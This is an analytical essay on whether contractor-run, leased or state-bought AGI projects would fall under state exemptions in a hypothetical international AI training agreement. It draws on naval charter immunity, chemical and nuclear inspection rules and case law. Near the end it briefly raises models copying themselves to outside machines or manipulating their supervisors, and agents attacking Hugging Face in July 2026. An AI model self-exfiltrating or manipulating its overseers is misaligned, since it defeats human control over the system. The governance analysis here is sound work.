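Besides bareboat charters, which come without a crew, the Navy uses two other kinds. Under a time charter it gets the ship and the owner's crew for a set period, and tells them where to go. Under a voyage charter it pays for one or more particular trips. The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) and the 2021 policy set out how much immunity the United States claims for each:

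| Ship | Owner | Crew | Immunity claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, government-operated | Government | Civil servants | Full |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated | Government | Company employees | Full |
| US-flagged bareboat charter | Usually a company | The government supplies or hires the crew | Full |
| US-flagged time charter | Company | Company employees | Full |
| US-flagged voyage charter | Company | Company employees | Usually only immunity from arrest and taxes |
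| Foreign-flagged time or voyage charter | Company | Company employees | None |

If a time-chartered ship has full immunity, its master must refuse when customs officers in a foreign port ask to search it. He cannot waive the immunity himself, and he needs approval from his superiors to hand over a crew list or physical evidence. He pays for tugs and fuel but not port taxes. If the ship breaks certain local rules, the host country can complain through diplomatic channels or order it to leave.

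The time-chartered ships are the best precedent for treating private property as state property. They are contractor-owned and contractor-operated (COCO), and a plant on the same terms would be private under the chemical regulations. The U.S. Navy justifies the ships' immunity by its control over what they do. They carry only non-commercial government cargo, and military officials direct them "completely and at all times". The owner keeps title and employs the sailors but has no say in the mission.

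Voyage charters are looser arrangements, and the United States claims less immunity for ships under them. It maintains that the US-flagged ones are legally entitled to full immunity, but its policy is normally to claim only freedom from arrest and taxation. Foreign officials may search such a ship, though the master asks them not to inspect military cargo. The Navy can still claim full immunity for a particular ship.

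The United States claims no immunity for a ship registered in another country, even if it carries only American tanks. Foreign officials can board and search it like any merchant ship, although the master asks them to leave the military cargo alone.

### Ships of the prepositioned force

The military keeps some ships loaded with combat equipment near likely trouble spots, in what the Navy calls the Afloat Prepositioned Force. According to Tufts University, the United States claims full immunity for time-chartered and voyage-chartered ships in this force, but normally claims only freedom from arrest and taxes for such ships outside it.

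That account is out of date. It relies on the 2007 edition of the Navy's handbook and a 2016 U.S. Navy policy message that has since been cancelled. That message already gave full immunity to US-flagged time charters, without limiting it to the prepositioned force. The handbook was updated in 2017 and again in 2022, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022).

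The 2022 handbook and the 2021 policy have no separate rule for the prepositioned force. A US-flagged time charter in that force has full immunity because it is a time charter, just as a supply ship on time charter elsewhere would. A US-flagged voyage charter is covered by the usual claim of limited immunity unless the Navy decides to assert more.

The U.S. government grants privileges to its own contractors, and the Navy extends the same privileges to foreign warships and auxiliaries visiting American ports. Similarly, if the United States argued that a company's data center was immune from inspection because officials directed its work, it could hardly object when China made the same argument about a Chinese company.

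Immunity also does not give a contractor all the powers of the state. A warship must be commanded by a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. Only military personnel may direct hostile acts, such as capturing an enemy ship or enforcing a blockade, whatever the vessel. A company's crew can therefore sail an immune supply ship but may not direct hostile acts from it.

### Contracted civilian aircraft

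An aircraft can also legally count as a state aircraft while an airline owns and flies it. According to the U.S. Navy handbook, civilian aircraft qualify if the Defense Department has contracted their full capacity and uses them in military service. An airliner the department chartered to fly soldiers to Kuwait would qualify, but an airliner on a scheduled flight would not if the department had only bought 40 seats for the same soldiers.

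As a matter of policy, the United States does not normally designate the airliners it charters as state aircraft. One reason may be that state aircraft, though immune from foreign search, generally need another country's permission to enter its airspace. A civilian charter can often rely on ordinary aviation arrangements, which is convenient if it is carrying only soldiers and their luggage.

### Title, operation, purpose and service

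These rules give different weight to owning an asset, running it, choosing its purpose and using it for the state.

| Rule | What decides the status | A company runs a government-owned asset | A company owns and runs the asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons and Additional Protocol regulations | Title or lease, operation, and who chooses the purpose | The government's, unless the company chooses the purpose | Private |
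| National security exclusion | The significance of the activity | Excluded if the activity is significant enough | Excluded if the activity is significant enough |
| Immunity for ships | Ownership or operation, and government non-commercial service | Immune while on that service | Can be immune if the government directs the ship |
| State aircraft | Government use, with full capacity required for civilian aircraft | Probably a state aircraft while in military service | Can qualify, but the United States rarely designates it |

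Legal ownership matters most in the chemical and nuclear regulations, where officials need an easy way to tell which agency is responsible for a site. It matters less at sea, because immunity is meant to stop one government from interfering with another's mission. A foreign search would interfere just as much with a supply ship the Navy had rented as with one it owned.

The purpose test and the time-charter rule both depend on who decides how property is used, which can matter more than who owns it. Government property can count as private under the purpose test if a tenant chooses what to do with it, and a private ship can count as the state's under the time-charter rule if the government makes all those choices.

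A government can use the national security exclusion whenever it considers an activity important enough, so this exclusion would give a state more freedom, and restrict foreign inspectors more, than the other exclusions would. Yet the chemical weapons rules show that a government can protect secrets without excluding a site altogether, as long as inspectors can check for what the treaty bans.

### Where the analogy with AI is weak

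These rules would fit a data center reasonably well, because it is a large, fixed building with an owner, an operator and an enormous electricity supply. Suppose the Energy Department leased a hall at a national laboratory to a frontier developer. Under the purpose test, the hall would be private if the developer could train whatever it liked, but the government's if the department approved every training run.

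The comparison with chartered ships fits model weights much less well, because the developer can copy them. When a time charter ends, the owner gets the ship back and the Navy can no longer use it, but the government and a developer may both still have the model when their contract ends.

Exclusive-use requirements therefore mean less for a model than for a ship or an aircraft, because a developer could give the Pentagon sole use of one copy and keep selling access to another. The Pentagon would have the full capacity of its own copy, in the sense of the aircraft rule, but the model would remain in commercial service.

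Copying also makes it easier to hide a violation. IAEA inspectors can sample air, water and soil and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which may remain after someone has moved the equipment. Deleting a file of weights leaves no such traces. Logs and power records might show that a large training run took place, but the operator controls the logs, and the power records would not show what the model could do.

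Managed access would be harder for AI than for chemical weapons. A chemical test can detect a nerve agent while revealing little else about a laboratory, but inspectors have no equally simple way to tell whether a covered rack of chips is running a permitted medical model or a prohibited one. They might need to see the code, the training data or the model's answers, which are the secrets the government and the developer would most want to protect.

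Even a thorough inspection of the leased hall could miss the main problem if the developer had sent a copy of the weights to its own data center the night before. The inspectors could correctly classify the building, the chips and everything running on them without learning about the copy.

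## Would a contractor-built AGI project be exempt?

Suppose the United States, China and other countries agree to limit AI training but want to leave state projects out. Their agreement might exempt AI systems that are:

- "owned by a State"
- "owned and operated by a State"
- "owned or operated by a State"
- "developed by or on behalf of a State"
- "used exclusively for national security"

These example wordings are not quoted from a treaty. "AI system" here mainly means the trained model, so who legally owns the weights matters more than who owns the building that houses them.

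An American project could take several forms, and these four, also illustrations, differ in who owns the model and who decides what to train:

- Government laboratory: a contractor trains a model from scratch at a GOCO site, and its contract gives the government title to the weights.
- Contract project: a company trains a model in its own data center with federal money, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) suggests. The company keeps the weights and sells a related model to the public.
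- Leased site: a company rents a hall on government land, installs its own chips, decides what to train and sells the results.
- State-bought company: the government buys all the shares in a developer but leaves the old managers in charge, and they go on selling its chatbot.

No tribunal has ruled on a case like these, so the answers in the table are predictions from comparable rules. "Inside" means the exemption covers the system, and "outside" means the agreement's limits apply to it.

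| Wording | Government laboratory | Contract project | Leased site | State-bought company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "owned by a State" | Inside | Outside | Outside | Disputed |
| "owned and operated by a State" | Disputed | Outside | Outside | Disputed |
| "owned or operated by a State" | Inside | Disputed | Outside | Disputed |
| "developed by or on behalf of a State" | Inside | Disputed | Outside | Disputed |
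| "used exclusively for national security" | Disputed | Disputed | Outside | Outside |

The leased site is outside every exemption because the company owns the model, runs it and sells it for its own profit. That result depends on the word "systems". If the agreement instead exempted "facilities owned by a State", the company could argue that everything inside was exempt because the government owned the building. The American chemical weapons rules needed an extra sentence to prevent this.

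### Contractors as operators

At the government laboratory, the government owns the model but the contractor's staff run it, so people would disagree about whether an exemption for systems "owned and operated by a State" applies.

The United States could cite the ruling on the USNS Fisher, the Navy ship with a private crew. It could also cite the chemical weapons rules, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security counts plants "operated by contractors to the agency" as owned and operated by that agency. A foreign government could cite the Sandia tax case.

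A foreign government could reply that American drafters mentioned contractors in those rules because "owned and operated" might not otherwise have covered them. On that reading, an agreement that did not mention contractors would leave them out.

International law supports arguments on both sides. In 1991 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, prepared draft articles on when one country's courts may hear a case against another country. Its commentary gives "operates" a wide meaning that includes possession, control, management and charter. But according to the next paragraph, if a state enterprise with its own legal personality runs a state-owned ship, claimants should sue the enterprise and not the state.

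A laboratory contractor is also a separate legal person, but officials can approve or refuse its work, while a state shipping line may be free to choose its own cargoes. The laboratory is therefore closer to the Fisher, and the American reading seems somewhat stronger as long as officials actually approve each training run.

Separating the owner from the operator can also leave a gap in enforcement. *The De Facto Demise Charterer*, a law journal article about the ship Giuseppe di Vittorio, describes a possible one in English law. If a separate company manages a state's ships and owes someone money, the creditor could arrest a ship of that fleet in an English port only if a court found that the company owned a ship in the fleet, or had taken the ship that the claim concerned on a bareboat charter. Inspectors could have a similar problem if an AI agreement placed duties on operators but allowed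 penalties only against the operator's property, because a laboratory contractor would own almost nothing on the site.

Changing "and" to "or" would settle the laboratory's status, because government ownership would be enough. It would also start a new dispute about the contract project, where the company owns the weights but the government might claim to operate them.

The government's best support comes from maritime law. According to the United Nations commentary, a state operates a ship it has chartered, "whether the charter is for a time or voyage, bare-boat or otherwise". The US Navy claims immunity for American-flagged ships on time charter because military officials direct them throughout the charter, even though a company owns and crews them. An official who could order or forbid each training run in a company's data center would have comparable control.

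However, the chemical weapons rules treat a plant that a company both owns and runs as private, even if the army is its only customer. The commission's recommendation does not specify who would choose the training runs, so it does not settle whether the project would be exempt. If a contract only ordered a finished model, the government would be a customer and the project would not be exempt. If officials had to approve every run, it might be. A government could therefore try to exempt a private data center by adding an approval clause to a contract, without buying anything.

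### Work on behalf of a state

An exemption for systems "developed by or on behalf of a State" does not depend on who owns them, so the contract project might qualify even though the company keeps the weights. The Council of Europe's explanatory report supports this reading, since it counts work under a contract with a public authority as work on that authority's behalf.

The opposing argument comes from the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections. It requires governments to declare certain research that they fund, and separately mentions research carried out on their behalf. If all publicly funded work were "on behalf of" the government, the drafters would not have needed both phrases. The commission's money could go to a company that was already developing a model for its own customers, and a subsidy does not obviously make that model the government's work.

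Earlier private spending makes the exemption even harder to claim. Say a company spends $5 billion training a model, and an intelligence agency then pays it $200 million to adapt the model for analysts. The company adapted the model on the agency's behalf, but it had developed the original for itself, and about 96 percent of the money was private. The exemption would have to cover either a model funded mostly with private money or only the adaptation, which can't work without the original.

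Drafters could reduce the problem by exempting only systems that a company develops from the start under a government contract. Few companies would choose this, since they could not build on their best existing models.

### A company that the state has bought

When a government buys a developer's shares, the developer normally still owns the weights. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this separation between a company and its shareholders in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003).

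Farm workers from Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Panama sued Dole and other companies over a pesticide. Dole brought two Israeli chemical companies into the case. The Israeli companies wanted to move it to federal court, which American law allows if a foreign state owns most of a company's shares. But Israel held its stake in them through other companies. In 1984–85, for example, Israel owned Israeli Chemicals, which held most of Dead Sea Works, which held most of Dead Sea Bromine, which held most of Bromine Compounds.

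The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the state must own the shares directly. The companies could not rely on Israel's alleged control over them, because "control and ownership" are "distinct concepts". According to vLex's summary of *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson*, a parent company does not own a subsidiary's assets merely because it owns the shares. On that reasoning, a model belonging to the company the state bought is not "owned by a State".

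The government could use the same case to argue the reverse. Under the American statute, a company counts as part of a foreign state if that state directly owns most of its shares. If the developer is part of the state, the state owns whatever the developer owns. A government that wanted to make this argument should buy the shares itself rather than through a holding company.

Justice Breyer disagreed with the majority about ownership. He thought "own" has no fixed technical meaning and that judges should look at the law's purpose. He pointed to an earlier case in which a "shipowner" could include a shareholder in the company that owned the ship. A tribunal that followed him would ask why the countries had exempted state systems. If they wanted to protect secret government work, a company that still sold a chatbot would have a weak claim to the exemption, whoever held its shares.

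The other three disputed answers for the state-bought company also depend mostly on whether the company is part of the state. If it is, the state operates and develops whatever the company does, so all the ownership and development wordings could cover its models. Otherwise, the company is the owner, operator and developer. The government might still claim under "owned or operated" that it controls the company through its power to dismiss the managers. But the United Nations commentary on state enterprises favours treating the company as the operator, and the managers' freedom to choose their own products would weaken the claim.

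Models developed before the purchase would fall outside the "developed by or on behalf of a State" exemption on either view, because a private company developed them for itself. Models developed afterward might be exempt. If so, the government would own a company with some exempt models and some covered ones, and a new model that reused parts of an old one could be either.

Countries have not agreed on when a state-owned body is part of the state. The European Convention on State Immunity does not count a separate legal body that can sue or be sued as part of the state, "even if that entity has been entrusted with public functions". That supports treating the state-bought company as separate from the state, but the American statute supports the opposite view.

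Court decisions in the United Nations survey vary as well. British judges have mostly looked at a body's legal structure. Lord Wilberforce admitted that the distinction between a state and the enterprises it controls "may appear artificial" but accepted it. A commercial court in Paris gave more weight to conduct. It refused immunity to the Soviet shipping company Morflot, which claimed to be a branch of the merchant marine ministry, because Morflot had done ordinary commercial business in France. Courts in Ontario held that New York's motorway authority was separate from the state, but that a Quebec energy corporation was part of the Quebec government.

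A smaller stake would give a government a much weaker claim. By late 2026 the US government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These included 10 percent of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. A golden share usually lets its holder veto certain decisions without owning much of the company. Neither stake would meet the majority requirement in the Dole case. Vetoing a few major decisions is also very different from operating a model, though a government might describe it as operating one if the test were "owned or operated".

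### Exclusive use

Ownership is irrelevant to an exemption for systems "used exclusively for national security". The leased site and the state-bought company do not qualify because both sell their models to the public, but the other two designs are harder to classify.

A government laboratory could use one model to study warheads and to find better battery materials. The EU's AI Act also uses the word "exclusively", and a regulator who read the agreement the same way as the Act would say that the battery work ended the exemption. American officials might prefer the Pentagon's approach to nuclear inspections, in which the national security exclusion can cover research and the United States has sole discretion to apply it. They could then argue that the battery work is exempt because submarines need batteries.

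A model that helps write the software for its successor is even harder to classify. An AGI project might use its models for this more than for anything else. If the army will use the successor, the coding is arguably national security work. But the successor may also have many civilian uses, and nobody can know all of them while the work is going on.

The Law of the Sea Convention has a broader exemption for ships. Article 32, quoted in *Immunities of warships and other government ships operated for non-commercial purposes*, preserves immunity for government ships that do no commercial work. The United Nations commentary on a similar UN rule mentions hospital ships, survey ships and dredgers. A government laboratory's battery research would probably meet a test of non-commercial government use but might fail a test of exclusive national security use.

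The dispute over the contract project is about how to treat copies of a model. The company might run one version for an intelligence agency and sell the public another built from the same base. Under the Council of Europe's approach to dual-use systems, the agency's use could be exempt. Under the AI Act's approach, the company would keep its duties if the two versions counted as the same model. Whether they did would depend on how the agreement defined "system", and a little extra training might be enough to make them different.

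### One model from training to sale

A single model can pass through several of these categories. For example, a contractor might spend the first half of 2030 training a model from scratch at a government laboratory, under a contract that gives the government title to the weights.

In July the Energy Department sends a copy to the Defense Department, whose own staff use it only to plan air defences. The laboratory keeps the original. In January 2031 the government lets the contractor take another copy, adapt it for insurance companies and license the result to them. The contractor owns the adapted version and runs it in its own data center.

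| Wording | During training | Defense Department's copy | Contractor's commercial version | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "owned by a State" | Exempt | Exempt | Exemption ends when the contractor takes title | The contract and the date of any transfer |
| "owned and operated by a State" | Disputed | Exempt | Exemption ends when the contractor takes title or runs it for itself | Title documents and records of who approves its use |
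| "owned or operated by a State" | Exempt | Exempt | Exemption ends once the state has neither title nor control | Title documents and records of who approves its use |
| "developed by or on behalf of a State" | Exempt | Exempt | Disputed; the exemption may never end | Training records and a comparison of the weights |
| "used exclusively for national security" | Disputed | Exempt | Exemption ends with the first commercial use | Records of how people use every copy |

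The national security exemption is weaker during training, when the model has no users and the government can only say how it intends to use it. United Nations lawyers faced a similar problem with ships. An early version of their draft covered ships "intended for use" in government service, but most of the lawyers later preferred to rely on actual use because intentions were too vague. One objected that this did not account for a new merchant ship sailing home empty from the shipyard. A model in training is also not yet in use, but the training itself may be what worries other countries most.

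The July transfer helps the government because its own employees now run the Defense Department's copy, which it owns. That copy qualifies even under "owned and operated". The laboratory's original is identical, but its status is still disputed because the contractor runs it.

The effect of the January licence depends on who holds title to the adapted version. If the contractor takes title, the exemption for systems "owned by a State" ends at that moment. But if the government keeps title and gives the contractor only a licence to sell access, the insurance companies would be using a commercial product that is still exempt because the state owns it. An exemption for systems "owned or operated by a State" has the same flaw.

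An exemption for systems "developed by or on behalf of a State" might never end, because later events cannot change who the original developer was working for. The contractor could argue that the insurance version is the government's model with minor changes, while inspectors could argue that adapting it was new development, which the contractor did for itself. Settling the dispute would require a rule on how much further training makes a new system.

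Under the national security wording, the commercial version loses its exemption with the first insurance customer. If "system" means the whole model and not a single copy, the air defence copy loses its exemption too. The Defense Department could then lose its exemption because of a sale it had no part in and perhaps did not know about.

The date on which inspectors judge ownership could also change the result. In the Dole case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered who owned the companies when the lawsuit began, because the statute uses the present tense "is" for share ownership. The United Nations draft bases its test on how a state was using a ship when the events behind the claim took place. If inspectors asked about the insurance version in March 2031, it would count as a private system under the Dole approach. Under the United Nations approach, the government could say that the 2030 training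 was exempt because it owned the model at the time.

Judging ownership on the day of the inspection would let a government buy a suspicious model the day before. Judging it at the time of the activity would prevent this, but inspectors would need reliable records from months or years earlier. The need for records seems easier to manage, because an agreement could require developers to keep them.

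Even a full set of contracts would not show where the insurance version came from. If the contractor had copied the government's file exactly, the two files' digital fingerprints would match. After a day of further training, the fingerprints would be completely different, and inspectors would have to compare the weights themselves. If the contractor had trained a new model on the old one's answers, the two sets of weights might not resemble each other.

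A government could certify the project's status instead of disclosing records. Under the United Nations draft, a certificate from a diplomat or another competent official counts as evidence that a ship was on government non-commercial service. A similar certificate for an AI model would reveal no secrets, but it would convince other countries only to the extent that they trusted the government that signed it.

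### Four drafting remedies

Drafters could avoid the argument about contractors by leaving out any exemption based on ownership. The agreement would apply to AI systems "whoever owns or operates them", so all four American designs would have the same status. Sensitive sites would get managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while the host hides unrelated secrets.

The main objection is that managed access may not yet be good enough for AI. A government that feared losing its code or its model's answers to inspectors might refuse to sign. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a national AGI project study controls built into the chips. If a chip could prove how much computing a run had used without revealing the data, inspectors could enforce a limit on the size of runs. They would still learn little about what the model could do.

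If countries insisted on an exemption, they could use the purpose test. This would exempt any system whose purposes the state decides, even if a contractor runs it. A system would lose the exemption if a company could "independently decide for what purposes" to train or use it. The quoted phrase comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which applies it to leased plants.

This would sort the designs fairly well. The government laboratory would be exempt, and the leased site would not. The state-bought company would not be exempt while its old managers chose its products. The contract project's exemption would depend on whether officials approved the training runs. The January 2031 insurance licence would end the exemption for the commercial version, even if the government kept title to it, because the contractor would choose the customers.

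The main objection is that a contract can give the state the power to decide while the developer makes the decisions in practice. Officials might approve every proposal from the developer within an hour because nobody in the agency understood it. To tell whether officials were really deciding, inspectors would need to see rejected proposals, changed plans and the messages behind them, which a government may guard more closely than the contract. A drafter could require officials to approve the size, data and users of each large run in writing, but they could still sign without understanding what they approved.

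A declared list would be easier to check. Each country would name its exempt sites when it joined, and any site missing from the list would be covered. Nobody would have to argue about whether a contractor was part of the state, because exemption would depend on the list, regardless of who owned the site. The countries could also limit the number of sites or the computing power at each one, since otherwise a government could list every large data center it had.

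The main objection to a list of places is that it suits chips better than models. In the 2030 example, the laboratory and the Defense Department could both be on the list, but the contractor's copy would leave over a network. The agreement could say that a copy loses its exemption when it leaves a listed site, but inspectors would then have to find the copy without access to the site it came from. A rival could also use the list to choose which buildings to attack, so some governments might want to keep it secret, which would defeat its purpose.

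The last remedy is to end the exemption when anyone releases the system commercially. This idea has a precedent in shipping law. Governments once claimed immunity for the merchant ships they ran, and a convention signed in Brussels in 1926 responded mainly by classifying ships by use instead of owner, according to the United Nations commentary. The commerce exception in the Oil Pollution Act works similarly. An AI agreement could end the exemption for every copy as soon as the developer sold access to the model or to anything trained from it.

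The rule would avoid the absurd result of an insurance company using an exempt product. It would also give the government a reason to control what its contractor does with the weights.

But commercial release may come long after the danger begins. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that catastrophic risks can arise during training or internal use. Someone could steal the weights, the developer's own staff could misuse them, or the model could copy itself to outside machines or manipulate the people supervising it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. A secret project that never sold anything, which is the kind other countries would fear most, would keep its exemption throughout.

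The rule could also discourage useful releases. If selling a medical version ended the air defence copy's exemption, the Defense Department would probably block the sale. Ending the exemption only for the commercial version would avoid this, but the original would stay exempt.

The purpose test, which deals with who chooses the work, could be combined with the release rule, which deals with what happens to the result. Neither would help much if the agreement aimed to prevent dangerous training anywhere. Of the four remedies, only having no owner-based exemption would then cover a state's own secret project, and improving managed access would be worth the effort.

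### The same words in other countries

Every party would apply the agreed words to its own developers. If "on behalf of a State" covered an American company with a Pentagon contract, it would also cover a Beijing company with a contract from the Chinese army. If "operated" included any project whose training runs officials had the power to approve, China could bring every large developer in the country under the term by giving its officials that power.

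A government whose laws make state-owned companies separate legal entities could call a developer separate from the state when it owed money and part of the state when it faced inspection. A 1987 Soviet law, for example, made each state enterprise a separate legal entity and excluded the state from responsibility for its obligations. The United Nations survey cites Chinese laws from 1986 and 1988 in the same discussion. The United States would have little basis to object, because it has claimed tax immunity for its New Mexico contractors while denying responsibility for injuries their employees caused.

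The June 1990 trade agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem. It barred "companies and organizations of either Party" from claiming immunity from lawsuits over commercial transactions, without trying to define which enterprises belonged to the state. The rule treated a Soviet ministry's trading company and a private American exporter alike. An AI agreement could similarly provide that no company, whoever owns it, may claim an exemption for a model it sells.

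American negotiators could test each wording by asking whether it would exempt the Chinese laboratory they most want to inspect. If it would, losing access to that laboratory would be a serious drawback of using the wording to protect an American one.
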